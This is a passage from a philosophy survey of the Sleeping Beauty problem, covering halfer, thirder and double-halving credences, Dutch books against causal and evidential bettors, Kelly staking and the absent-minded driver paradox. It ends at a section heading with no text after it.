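Lewis's answer looks worse when Beauty can bet on it. In another of Bostrom's stories, the researchers will toss a fair coin ten times. If all ten tosses land heads, they wake Beauty only once, on Monday. Otherwise, they keep waking her for a million days. On Monday they tell her the day and offer her one bet. It pays her $1,000 if all ten tosses land heads and costs her $100,000 if they don't. The chance of ten heads is 1/1024, but Bostrom calculates that by Lewis's reasoning she should be 99.8% confident of winning, which would make the bet worth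 about $798 to her.

Elga's conclusion is also extreme, but it concerns a person who doesn't know what day it is and will wake far more often on tails, while Lewis's concerns a person who knows what day it is and has a coin toss ahead of her. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* objects that she then has no more relevant information than any other well-rested person predicting a coin toss. This is a good reason to think her credence in heads should be 1/2 once she knows it is Monday, whatever one thinks it should be on waking.

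### Three claims in conflict

If Beauty gives Tuesday any probability on waking and updates by conditioning, her credence in heads can't be 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday, though many people would like it to be. If she starts at 1/2 and considers the two tails days equally likely, learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3. Similarly, someone in the Incubator who conditions can't be at 1/2 both before and after seeing a black beard. Thirders reject 1/2 on waking, Lewis rejected 1/2 on Monday, and double halfers reject the ordinary use of conditioning.

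In *Credence and self-location*, Peter J. Lewis (2010) tries to keep all three principles. He assigns a credence of 1/2 to the uncentred proposition that the coin landed heads, and 1/3 to the centred proposition that it landed heads and today is Monday. He can do this because he denies that an uncentred proposition is a special kind of centred one. This view has a serious drawback. Beauty knows that the coin landed heads if and only if it landed heads and today is Monday, so she would have different credences in two propositions that she is certain are either both true or both false.

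### Double halving

Bostrom proposes a "hybrid" view that gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after Beauty learns that it is Monday. He defends it with the argument he used for the person who sees a black beard in the mirror. If the researchers are going to tell Beauty when it is Monday, heads gives her one moment before the news and one after it, and tails gives her the same two plus a third on Tuesday. Before the news, she could be at the heads moment, with probability 1/2, or at either of two tails moments, with probability 1/4 each. After the news, she is at a kind of moment that occurs once on heads and once on tails, so heads has a probability of 1/2.

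As with the beard, her earlier credence of 2/3 was conditional on being at a moment without the news. Bostrom adds that she had no defined credence in heads conditional on being at a moment with the news, because she gave those moments a probability of zero. He concludes that she has not violated conditioning, but the defence still needs a rule for when such a change of moment matters.

The hybrid view also makes Beauty's credence depend on how often the researchers repeat the experiment. Suppose that they run it in two consecutive weeks and she cannot tell which week it is. There are then two awakenings if both coins land heads, three if they differ and four if both land tails. Dividing each outcome's probability of 1/4 among its awakenings gives

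P(this week's coin landed heads) = 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 5/12.

With many repetitions, the figure approaches 1/3. Bostrom counts this in favour of his hybrid view, because about a third of Beauty's actual awakenings in a long series will follow heads. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* replies that this result depends on Beauty forgetting the earlier weeks. If she remembers how many times she has been through the experiment, the hybrid view gives 1/2 every week, even though about a third of the awakenings in the series still follow heads.

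Other double halfers state a general rule in which you revise the probabilities of worlds using only the uncentred part of your evidence, then divide each world's probability among the centres that fit everything you know. "It is Monday" is true at some time in both worlds, so learning it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. The rule gives worlds the same probabilities as SSSA with the minimal reference class. Christopher Meacham has defended one version, and a framework by Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle gives the same answers about Beauty.

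Vincent Conitzer found a simple counterexample to the rule of updating only on uncentred evidence. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coins land, and forgets Monday's awakening. The researchers toss one fair coin for each day and show her that day's coin when she wakes. Before she looks, her credence that the two coins match should clearly be 1/2. Suppose she sees heads. Her uncentred evidence is then that at least one coin landed heads, which leaves three equally probable worlds: heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads. The coins match in only one of them, so the rule gives 1/3. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails, so her credence falls whichever face she sees.

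She therefore knows before she looks that looking will lower her credence to 1/3 whatever she sees. This violation of Reflection is much harder to excuse than the one in Elga's case, because it happens within one awakening, with no memory loss between the two credences. Seeing one fair coin should give her no evidence about another. Strong SIA gives the right answer, and so does SSSA if all the awakenings share a class. Heads is showing at four equally probable moments, two of which are in the world where both coins landed heads.

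The counterexample does not affect Lewis, whose method agrees with SSSA here. Bostrom can escape it by putting the moments when Beauty sees heads in the same reference class as those when she sees tails. He must then explain why these moments belong together but the moments before and after she learns that it is Monday do not. Some evidential decision theorists still support a generalised form of double halving because of how it combines with their theory of choice.

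### A halfer and a thirder in 2026

Zhang defends Lewis's credences in heads, 1/2 on waking and 2/3 after learning that it is Monday, and rejects double halving. Zhang starts from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. When a quantum measurement replaces the coin toss, Na'ama Hallakoun, Berry Groisman and Lev Vaidman give equal weight to heads and tails on each of the two days, remove heads-and-Tuesday because Beauty is asleep, and arrive at a credence of 1/3 in heads. Zhang objects that reality branches only once, so the heads branch has a weight of 1/2 and Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2.

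Zhang is right about the weight of the branch, but thirders already agree that an ordinary coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether Beauty's credence should match that chance when the other branch contains two of her awakenings. Replacing possible worlds with actual branches doesn't settle this question.

Zhang develops Marc Burock's objection to Elga. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, learning that it is Monday also tells Beauty that they have not tossed it yet. In the original story they have already tossed it, so she would not learn this. Zhang moves the toss back to Sunday and calculates that heads has a probability of 2/3 on Monday. But the calculation assumes that heads-and-Monday has a probability of 1/2 on waking, which is the point in dispute. Zhang also compares thirders to the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert,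 who thought that the probability of at least one heads in two tosses is 2/3 because he treated "heads", "tails then heads" and "tails then tails" as equally probable. The comparison would be fair to someone who spread credence evenly over the awakenings, but Elga does not make this mistake, since his argument gives 1/7 for the biased coin.

Burock's objection does show how much support the Monday step gets from the toss being in the future. Bostrom points out that the experiment could depend on a digit of π instead. Suppose that the researchers wake Beauty again only if the trillionth digit is odd, and that on Sunday she thinks odd and even equally likely. There is then no future toss whose chance her credence could match. A thirder has to say that learning that it is Monday still returns her credence to 1/2, because it removes her only reason for favouring the hypothesis with more awakenings.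 Strong SIA implies this, but Elga's appeal to a fair coin does not.

Zhang also discusses Michael Titelbaum's argument for 1/3, in which a friend of Beauty's rolls a die on Sunday. If the result is odd, he shows her a red paper on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he reverses the colors. If the coin lands heads, she sees only Monday's paper. When she sees red, she can rule out heads with an even roll, which leaves three equally probable combinations of coin and die. The coin landed heads in one of the three, so the probability of heads is 1/3. The same reasoning applies if she sees blue, so Titelbaum concludes that the probability must have been 1/3 before she looked.

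Zhang replies that this does not follow, because on tails Beauty sees both colors at some time. "Red appears" and "blue appears" each have probability 3/4, so they are not mutually exclusive and Beauty cannot average over them. The arithmetic is correct, but Zhang accepts that the probability of heads is 1/3 conditional on either one. Beauty's credence in heads would then start at 1/2 and drop to 1/3 whichever color she saw, which is the fault in Conitzer's example. A halfer can avoid this by using the evidence "I see red now", which has probability 1/2 on both heads and tails and so leaves heads at 1/2. Zhang also argues from bets, and Abramowitz (2025) does the same for the opposite side in *Sleeping Kelly*, but such arguments require assumptions about how Beauty chooses.

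*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, a doctoral thesis, argues that the probability of heads is 1/3, using the fact that Beauty is awake *now*. Walleghem (2024) published the core of this argument two years earlier in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*. Suppose the experiment lasts 48 hours and each awakening lasts z hours. The probability that Beauty is awake at a given moment is z/48 on heads and 2z/48 on tails. Being awake therefore doubles the odds of tails and gives heads a probability of 1/3, whatever z is. Zhang instead uses the evidence that Beauty wakes at some time, which is certain on both heads and tails and so doesn't change the probability of heads.

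The thesis assumes that Beauty can treat the present as a random moment from the whole 48 hours, including when she is asleep. This amounts to SSSA with sleeping moments in the reference class. Both worlds then contain 48 hours of moments, so SSSA gives the same answer as strong SIA. If the class contains only waking moments, the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

The thesis argues that being awake is informative by considering a Beauty who knows that she is dreaming. If each awakening lasts 23 hours, she should be about 93% confident of heads, because on tails she sleeps for only 2 of the 48 hours. That seems right for someone who can notice that she is asleep. But in dreamless sleep she has no experience and cannot wonder what time it is, so it is much less clear that she could have found herself in that state.

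The thesis then adds an outsider, Prince Probability, who does not know what day it is. He opens Beauty's door and finds her awake. He might have found her asleep, so he is right to lower his credence in heads to 1/3. His visit seems to tell Beauty nothing about the coin, so the thesis concludes that her credence should already have been 1/3. A halfer like Lewis can agree that she learns nothing and hold that her credence stays at 1/2. But she and the Prince would then disagree about the coin even after telling each other everything they know.

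*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* works through a similar case, in which a Prince also takes part and wakes on both days. If he and Beauty each sample only from their own awakenings, she assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and he assigns it 1/3. If they sample from both sets of awakenings, they agree on 2/5. Adding other people's awakenings moves their shared answer towards 1/3. To agree with her companion, a halfer therefore has to widen her reference class, which means giving up the answer 1/2.

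The same paper describes a case without memory loss. A sailor has a partner in each of two ports and tosses a coin. On tails, he will have a child with each partner. On heads, he will have a child only in the port that comes first in a guidebook he has not yet read. You are his child and know all this, but you have not seen the guidebook. Your mother was certain to have his child on tails and had only a 1/2 chance on heads, so she should be 1/3 confident that you are his only child. If you later find that your port comes first, the probability rises to 1/2, just as it does for a thirder who learns that it is Monday.

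It is hard to see why you should disagree with your mother when you both have the same information. A halfer can appeal to Bostrom's objection to SIA, that you could never have discovered that you did not exist, but must then accept that mother and child should give different answers to a question about their own family.

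## Why betting odds do not settle the credence

Betting is one way to test a credence. Someone who is 2/3 confident of tails should normally pay up to 67p for a ticket that pays £1 on tails. But Beauty bets twice if the coin lands tails and only once if it lands heads, so her price depends on how she thinks about her other bet as well as on her credence. Seeing whether halfers or thirders lose money therefore may not show whose credence is right.

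### One coupon, four prices

Suppose Beauty may buy one coupon each time she wakes. It costs p pounds and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She wants to end the experiment with as much money as possible (if she cared only about today's winnings, she might choose differently). The awakenings feel alike, so on tails she will make the same choice both times. Let t be her credence in tails.

Under CDT, she considers only the coupon in front of her. It gains her 1 − p on tails and loses her p on heads, so buying it is worth

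t(1 − p) − (1 − t)p = t − p,

and she will pay anything up to t. Under EDT, she counts both coupons on tails, so buying is worth

2t(1 − p) − (1 − t)p,

which falls to zero when p = 2t/(1 + t). The halfer's and the thirder's credences therefore give four prices.

| Decision theory | Credence in tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 (halfer) | 1/2 |
| CDT | 2/3 (thirder) | 2/3 |
| EDT | 1/2 (halfer) | 2/3 |
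| EDT | 2/3 (thirder) | 4/5 |

On Sunday, a plan of always buying has an expected value of ½ × 2(1 − p) − ½p = 1 − 3p/2, which is positive when the price p is below 2/3. In a hundred runs with fifty heads and fifty tails, she would buy 150 coupons, and 100 of them would pay. At 60 pence, the causal halfer refuses to buy and misses an average profit of 10 pence per run. At 75 pence, the evidential thirder buys and loses an average of 12.5 pence per run.

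The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both pay the best price for a coupon although they assign different probabilities to heads, so we cannot infer Beauty's credence from the price she pays. This match also occurs beyond coupons, and there are general theorems about it.

The betting argument depends on how Beauty's winnings add up. In an additive game, her total is the sum of what she earns at each awakening. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that in such games a causal thirder always maximises her expected total, as judged on Sunday, while a causal halfer sometimes fails to. Conitzer doubts that this result settles what Beauty's credence should be, because in other games people can make strange choices for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

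Suppose the researchers charge for and honour at most one coupon per run, even if Beauty buys two. Judged on Sunday, the most she should pay is now 50p. A causal thirder who expects to buy at her other awakening thinks that buying now gains her nothing on tails, so she refuses at any price. If she expects not to buy at the other awakening, she will pay up to 67p, which is more than she should. Her credence is the same as before, but acting on it no longer leads to the best plan.

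### Hitchcock's bets and Arntzenius's reply

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. Many philosophers think accepting one is a sign of irrationality if the bookmaker plays fair. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, requires that the person would still accept the bets if she knew exactly when the bookmaker would offer them. Without this rule, a cheat could take money from anyone who thinks rain is 50% likely by letting her bet on rain only when he knew it would stay dry, and on dry weather only when he knew it would rain.

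Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders that breaks the rule. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins £15 on heads and loses £15 on tails. On Monday, she takes one that loses £20 on heads and wins £10 on tails, which is fair if her credence in heads is 1/3. Together, the bets lose her £5 however the coin lands. But if the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, and Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in heads then returns to 1/2 and she refuses the bet. If he also offers it on Tuesday, she wins £10 each day on tails and ends up £5 ahead.

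In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock found a fair Dutch book that works against some halfers. His bookmaker sleeps, wakes and forgets just as Beauty does, so he has to offer the same bet at every awakening and she learns nothing from his offers. On Sunday, he offers a bet that loses £15 on heads and wins £15 on tails. At each awakening, he offers one that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails. Both bets look fair to Beauty if she gives heads a probability of 1/2, and a few extra pence on every outcome would make her want them. If she takes them all, she loses £15 and wins £10 on heads, or wins £15 and loses £10 twice on tails, so she ends up about £5 worse off either way.

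The waking bet is equivalent to selling 20 of the coupons at 50p each. The causal halfer is willing to sell at that price because she values each coupon at 50p, but any price below 67p is too low when judged on Sunday.

Frank Arntzenius had already pointed out in 2002 that halfers need not accept such bets. He compared Beauty's two awakenings to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. If Beauty follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she expects that accepting would mean losing £10 twice on tails, so the waking bet is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −£5, and she refuses it. Briggs shows that a halfer who follows causal decision theory slightly prefers to accept, regardless of what she expects to do at the other awakening, because accepting now changes her expected winnings by ½ × 10 − ½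 × 10 = 0, plus the extra pence.

EDT does not protect every halfer from a sure loss. Kai Draper and Joel Pust devised a Dutch book against those who, like Lewis, raise their credence in heads to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday. For example, the bookmaker could sell Beauty Hitchcock's Sunday bet. On Monday, whichever way the coin fell, he tells her the day and offers a second bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails. The second bet is fair at a credence of 2/3, but together the two bets lose £5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Causal and evidential reasoners are equally exposed because Beauty makes the second bet only once. Double halfers refuse the second bet because their credence in heads stays at 1/2.

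People disagree about whether a rational halfer can use Arntzenius's reply. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* agrees that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would turn down the waking bet, but argues that Beauty should not follow EDT, because a bet's "news value" is not a reason to refuse it. Zhang argues that EDT is the right theory for this case and that halfers are therefore correct.

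One of Zhang's reasons is that CDT normally applies when the relevant facts lie in the past, whereas on Monday, Beauty's Tuesday choice is still in the future. But under CDT, only an act's effects matter, and the drug prevents Monday's choice from affecting Tuesday's. Zhang also considers a version with a hundred awakenings on tails. A causal halfer who took Hitchcock's waking bet every time would lose £1,000, and an evidential halfer would avoid this loss. A causal thirder would avoid it too, because her credence in heads would be only 1/101.

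Zhang also suggests that a causal halfer who foresees the trap should stay out of the experiment unless the waking bet is worth accepting every time. The extra money on each outcome would have to exceed £3.33, so that she won more than £13.33 on heads and lost less than £6.67 at each awakening on tails. She would then demand odds of at least two to one, as a causal thirder does. She saves money this way, but she gives up the link between her credence and her betting that made her a target.

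### A sure loss for evidential thirders

Briggs devised a matching Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, such as those who combine EDT with strong SIA. Let e be a small sum, such as 10p, that makes each bet slightly attractive.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | 15 + 2e | −15 + e |
| Bet at each awakening | −20 + e | 5 + e |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −5 + 3e | −5 + 3e |

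On Sunday, her credence in heads is 1/2, so she values the first bet at

½(15 + 2e) + ½(−15 + e) = 3e/2.

When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/3. She also assumes that on tails she will accept the second bet at both awakenings, so she values it at

⅓(−20 + e) + ⅔ × 2(5 + e) = 5e/3.

Both values are positive, so she accepts every bet. On heads, her total is (15 + 2e) + (−20 + e) = −5 + 3e. On tails, it is (−15 + e) + 2(5 + e), which is also −5 + 3e. If e is 10p, she values the Sunday bet at 15p and the waking bet at about 17p, but she is certain to lose £4.70.

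Apart from e, the waking bet is the same as buying 25 coupons at 80p each, the highest price an evidential thirder will pay. A causal thirder values the bet at −10/3 + e and an evidential halfer values it at −5 + 3e/2, so both refuse it.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* points out that an evidential thirder can avoid the loss if she can bind herself in advance. On Sunday, she has not yet updated on being awake, so she would commit to accepting only the first bet. She loses if she wakes without having made a commitment, but whether that loss gives her any reason to change her beliefs is a separate question.

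Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books of this kind. Let P(w) be the probability that Beauty gives to world w on her uncentred evidence alone. Let N(w) be the number of awakenings in w that could be her present one, and X(w) the amount that a bet brings her at each of them. Both agents accept the bet exactly when

Σ P(w) × N(w) × X(w) > 0.

The causal thirder multiplies by N(w) when she forms her credences, because she gives more weight to worlds with more awakenings. The evidential halfer does so when she calculates her winnings, because she expects to make the same bet at every awakening. An evidential thirder multiplies by N(w) at both steps, and a causal halfer at neither.

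In the original story, the sum is the bet's expected total as judged on Sunday. If every bet that Beauty accepts has a positive expected total, so does the whole set, which therefore cannot lose money on both heads and tails. Briggs's proof extends this to people who also learn something about the world between bets. It assumes that Beauty makes the same choice at awakenings she cannot tell apart, and that accepting a bet is not evidence about the coin.

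Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. So Hitchcock's bets support thirding only for someone who already accepts causal decision theory, and Briggs's bets support halfing only for someone who already accepts evidential decision theory.

### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's proof also assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) describes a case where her information differs between awakenings and EDT leads to a sure loss whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

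Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday whatever happens, and she forgets Monday's awakening. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. She can see the color of the room she is in. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers her a bet that costs £20 and pays £42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, but not in a grey one, he offers her a bet that costs £24 and pays £33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color to Monday's.

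| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Waking bets | −24 | +9 and +9 | +9 and +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out "black, then grey", and each of the other three possibilities contains exactly one white room. Conitzer therefore expects halfers and thirders to agree that the three are equally likely, so the probability that there is no grey room is 2/3. A causal decision theorist refuses the bet because it costs £24 and its expected payout is 2/3 × £33 = £22.

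An evidential decision theorist in a white room knows that she would face the same problem in a black room. If she accepts in one, she almost certainly accepts in the other, so she expects to gain £18 if there is no grey room and lose £24 if there is. Accepting is therefore worth ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = £4. She accepts in white rooms and, by the same reasoning, in black ones. Judged on Sunday, however, always accepting the waking bet loses an average of £3, since it gains £18 half the time and loses £24 the other half.

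Conitzer attributes her mistake to a biased selection of cases. She uses her present choice to predict what she does in black rooms, but she has just ruled out the possibility that contains the only black room where accepting would lose her money. She therefore counts the gains from betting in black rooms but not the loss.

Beauty could avoid the trap by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. We can also suppose that a brain scan has shown Beauty that a room's color doesn't influence her decisions. Conitzer notes that the trap still works if she is only 99% confident that her choices match. By the same calculation, any confidence above 2/3 is enough.

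A halfer might instead put the white and black awakenings in one reference class and leave the grey awakening out. SSSA then gives "white, then grey" a probability of 1/2 when she sees white. The waking bet is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −£3, so she refuses it. Conitzer objects that it is hard to justify leaving out the grey awakening without mentioning that the bookmaker offers no bet in that room, and a credence about the coins should not depend on the bookmaker's plans.

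The same problem arises without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes whenever Beauty would have been in a white room, and the other whenever she would have been in a black one. If both follow EDT, each accepts the waking bet for the reason just given, and their account loses £2 whatever happens. Conitzer admits that a sure loss is weaker evidence of irrationality for a pair than for one person, since rational players can both do badly in a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike those players, though, these two want exactly the same thing.

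Conitzer's argument is a stronger objection to EDT than Briggs's Dutch book, because changing one's credence in the original coin toss does not avoid the loss. It gives no direct support to thirders, since they and halfers agree about the rooms, but it weakens Arntzenius's defence of halfers, which relied on EDT. Conitzer notes that the argument doesn't seem to apply when a choice is evidence about something in the agent's surroundings, such as a predictor's decision, so an evidential decision theorist might defend EDT only in those cases.

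### Betting a share of one's wealth

So far, Beauty has bet fixed sums and tried to maximise her expected total. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, objects that a bettor cannot plan a series of bets sensibly without knowing how large the stakes are relative to her wealth. Someone who keeps betting a fixed sum at even odds on a fair coin will eventually go bankrupt. The objection is fair for long series of bets, but it does not answer Hitchcock's argument against the causal halfer, because a certain loss of £5 leaves her worse off however rich she is.

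In Abramowitz's version, Beauty goes through the experiment many times and stakes a fraction of her wealth on each bet. On Sunday, she can stake a fraction a on tails at even odds, and at each awakening a fraction b. If she wanted to maximise her expected wealth, she would stake everything every time. That would multiply her wealth by eight on tails and reduce it to nothing on heads, which is an average of four, but sooner or later she would be ruined. Abramowitz thinks she should maximise the long-run growth of her wealth instead. When heads and tails are equally frequent, her wealth is multiplied in each run by an average factor of

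√[(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 + a)(1 + b)²].

This is greatest when a = 0 and b = 1/3, which makes her wealth grow by about 9% per run.

The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly published in 1956, connects these fractions to probabilities. At even odds, the stake that maximises growth is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A stake of zero on Sunday therefore corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for tails, and a stake of 1/3 on waking corresponds to 2/3. The best stake for whole runs, as judged on Sunday, is thus the one a thirder would choose on waking when considering a single bet. Abramowitz concludes that Beauty should be a thirder.

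However, an evidential halfer chooses the same stake. The logarithm of Beauty's wealth is a sum with one term for each bet, so this is another additive game, with growth in place of pounds. An evidential halfer expects to make the bet twice on tails, so she maximises

½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b),

which is also greatest at b = 1/3. A causal halfer stakes nothing on waking and an evidential thirder stakes 3/5. These are the stakes that the Kelly criterion gives for probabilities of 1/2 and 4/5, the prices that the same agents paid for a coupon. When Abramowitz infers a credence of 2/3 from a stake of 1/3, the inference assumes that Beauty evaluates each bet on its own, as a causal decision theorist would.

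Abramowitz's proof that halfers are open to Dutch books, even if they accept only bets that make their wealth grow, relies on the same assumption. With numbers close to those in the proof, Beauty loses 35% of her wealth on heads and doubles it on tails in the Sunday bet. In the waking bet, she gains 50% on heads and loses 33% on tails. A causal halfer accepts both bets because 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 and 1.5 × 0.67 = 1.005 are both greater than 1. She ends up with 0.65 × 1.5 = 97.5% of her wealth on heads and 2 × 0.67² = 90% on tails. An evidential halfer counts the 33% loss twice, gets 1.5 × 0.67² = 0.67, and refuses the waking bet, as does Abramowitz's thirder.

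Even if Beauty cares only about accuracy, she must still choose how to combine penalties across awakenings. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, gives a credence h in heads a penalty of (1 − h)² if the coin landed heads and h² if it landed tails. If we add the penalties from every awakening, the expected total is ½(1 − h)² + ½ × 2h², which is smallest at h = 1/3. If we average them over the awakenings in each world, the expected penalty is ½(1 − h)² + ½h², which is smallest at h = 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should minimise the total and evidential decision theorists the average. An evidential reasoner already treats an error at one awakening as a sign of the same error at the other, so adding the penalties would make her count it twice.

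## The absent-minded driver and the pairing of credences with decision theories

Briggs's proof that causal thirders and evidential halfers bet well applies to cases like Sleeping Beauty, where a coin determines how often Beauty wakes. In other cases, an agent's own choice determines whether she will face the same choice again. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) introduced the standard example, which they called the paradox of the absentminded driver, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*.

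A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in the bar, but he cannot leave himself a reminder.

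He cannot plan to pass the first exit and take the second, because he will not know which is which. If he has to settle on one action, he should plan never to exit, which gives him 1 instead of 0. But he can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose that at each exit he continues with probability p, drawing afresh each time. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

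U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the plan's expected payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him an expected payoff of 1.25. Randomising helps because it lets him act differently at two places he cannot tell apart. John Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising never helps an agent who can always tell whether she has faced the same decision before, even if she forgets other things.

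### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, so he plans never to exit. He is then certain to pass both exits, and when he reaches one he may reasonably think it equally likely to be either. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth 1. He therefore wants to abandon the plan, although his preferences have not changed and he always knew that he would reach an exit. But if he exits whenever he can, then any exit he reaches must be the first, where he ought to continue, so his reasoning leads him back to continuing.

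The same thing happens if he can randomise. With p at 2/3, he reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first over many trips, so on reaching an exit he is 3/5 confident that it is the first. Suppose he keeps this belief and chooses a new p for this exit and any later one. The new plan seems to be worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is greatest at p = 1/3. It comes to 1.8 there, against 1.6 if he leaves p at 2/3. Judged from the bar, however, a plan with p = 1/3 is worth only 1.

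He would not stay at 1/3 either. Under that plan he should be 3/4 confident that he is at the first exit, and by the same calculation he should then continue with probability 1/2. The plan is stable only at p = 4/9, where the belief it implies leads back to the same plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent plan. Judged from the bar, it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than he could get, because he exits too often.

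The driver exits too often because he counts his choice at the second exit twice, once for the possibility that he is there now and again because he assumes that, if he is at the first exit, his present choice will also settle what he does at the second. He counts his choice at the first exit only once.

### Thirding and double halving in general

To say which beliefs would avoid this, we need to extend the rules from Sleeping Beauty to cases where the agent's plan affects where she is likely to be. In game theory, an "information set" is a group of decision points that an agent cannot tell apart, such as the driver's two exits. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) define two rules for an agent who follows a plan μ and finds herself somewhere in an information set I.

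Generalised thirding weights each decision point by how often she reaches it. Her credence in being at a point h in I is

P(h | μ) / F(I | μ),

where P(h | μ) is the probability of reaching h under the plan, and F(I | μ) is the sum of these probabilities over all the points in I. This sum is the expected number of visits to I and can be greater than 1.

Generalised double halving conditions only on the fact that she reaches I at least once. Her credence in being on a complete route z, from the start to one of the possible endings, is

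P(z | μ) / P(I | μ)

if z passes through I, and zero if it does not. Here P(I | μ) is the probability of reaching I at least once. If a route visits I several times, she divides its probability equally among the visits.

In Sleeping Beauty, thirding gives heads a probability of 1/3, as strong SIA does, and double halving gives it 1/2, as SSSA does with the minimal reference class. For a driver who continues with probability p at each exit, the probability of being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p) under thirding and 1 − p/2 under double halving. At p = 2/3, these are 3/5 and 2/3.

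Piccione and Rubinstein had proposed both rules under other names. They used thirding in their main analysis but also found double halving reasonable. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out an oddity in the thirder's view. The driver values his best plan at 4/3 in the bar, but he is certain to value it at 8/5 at the first exit he reaches. There he would refuse an offer of 1.5 to abandon the trip, though he would have accepted it in the bar. A double halver values the plan at 4/3 in both places. This counts in favour of double halving if a valuation should change only when one learns something. A thirder can answer that the driver may make the same valuation twice on a single trip, so the figure is a guide to what to do at an exit and not a price for the whole drive.

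### Which drivers keep to the plan

A thirder who follows CDT and plans to continue with probability 2/3 is 3/5 confident that he is at the first exit. He holds fixed that he follows this plan at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he will get home with probability 1/3 and reach the motel with probability 2/3, which is worth 2 on average. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He has no reason to change his plan, and 2/3 is the only value of p for which this is true.

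A double halver who follows EDT reaches the same plan by different reasoning. He takes his present choice of p to apply at both exits. He is certain to reach at least one exit whatever he does, so the three endings have the same probabilities as they did in the bar. He therefore values each p at 4p − 3p² and chooses 2/3.

The other two combinations go wrong in opposite directions. A causal double halver with p at 2/3 values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so he prefers to continue. An evidential thirder's belief about where he is varies with the p he is considering. He values each p at 2(4p − 3p²)/(1 + p), which favours exiting more often. The table gives the plan each driver can keep to once he is on the road, with its value as judged from the bar.

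| | Thirding | Double halving |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 | p ≈ 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| EDT | p ≈ 0.53, worth 1.28 | p = 2/3, worth 1.33 |

The driver who settles on 4/9 does not fit anywhere in the table. He assumes that his new choice controls what he does at the exit ahead, but he does not treat it as evidence about what he did at the exit he may already have passed.

Several game theorists replied that the paradox disappears once we are clear about what the driver controls. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, and that any reasoning that convinces him there must also convince him at the other exit. Their argument amounts to CDT with thirding. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, asked why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he knows that he may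 soon face the same situation. This is a good objection to CDT, but it does not support 4/9. A driver who takes it seriously should reason evidentially, and he will then keep to the best plan if he is also a double halver.

Itzhak Gilboa treated the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to come first and each taking the other's behaviour as given. Continuing with probability 2/3 is an equilibrium between them. Another equilibrium is for one agent always to exit and the other always to continue, which is worth 2 on average because the one who continues comes first half the time. The real driver cannot do this because he cannot know which agent he is supposed to be. A causal analysis therefore needs the further condition that he follows the same plan at both exits.

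### How the solutions nest

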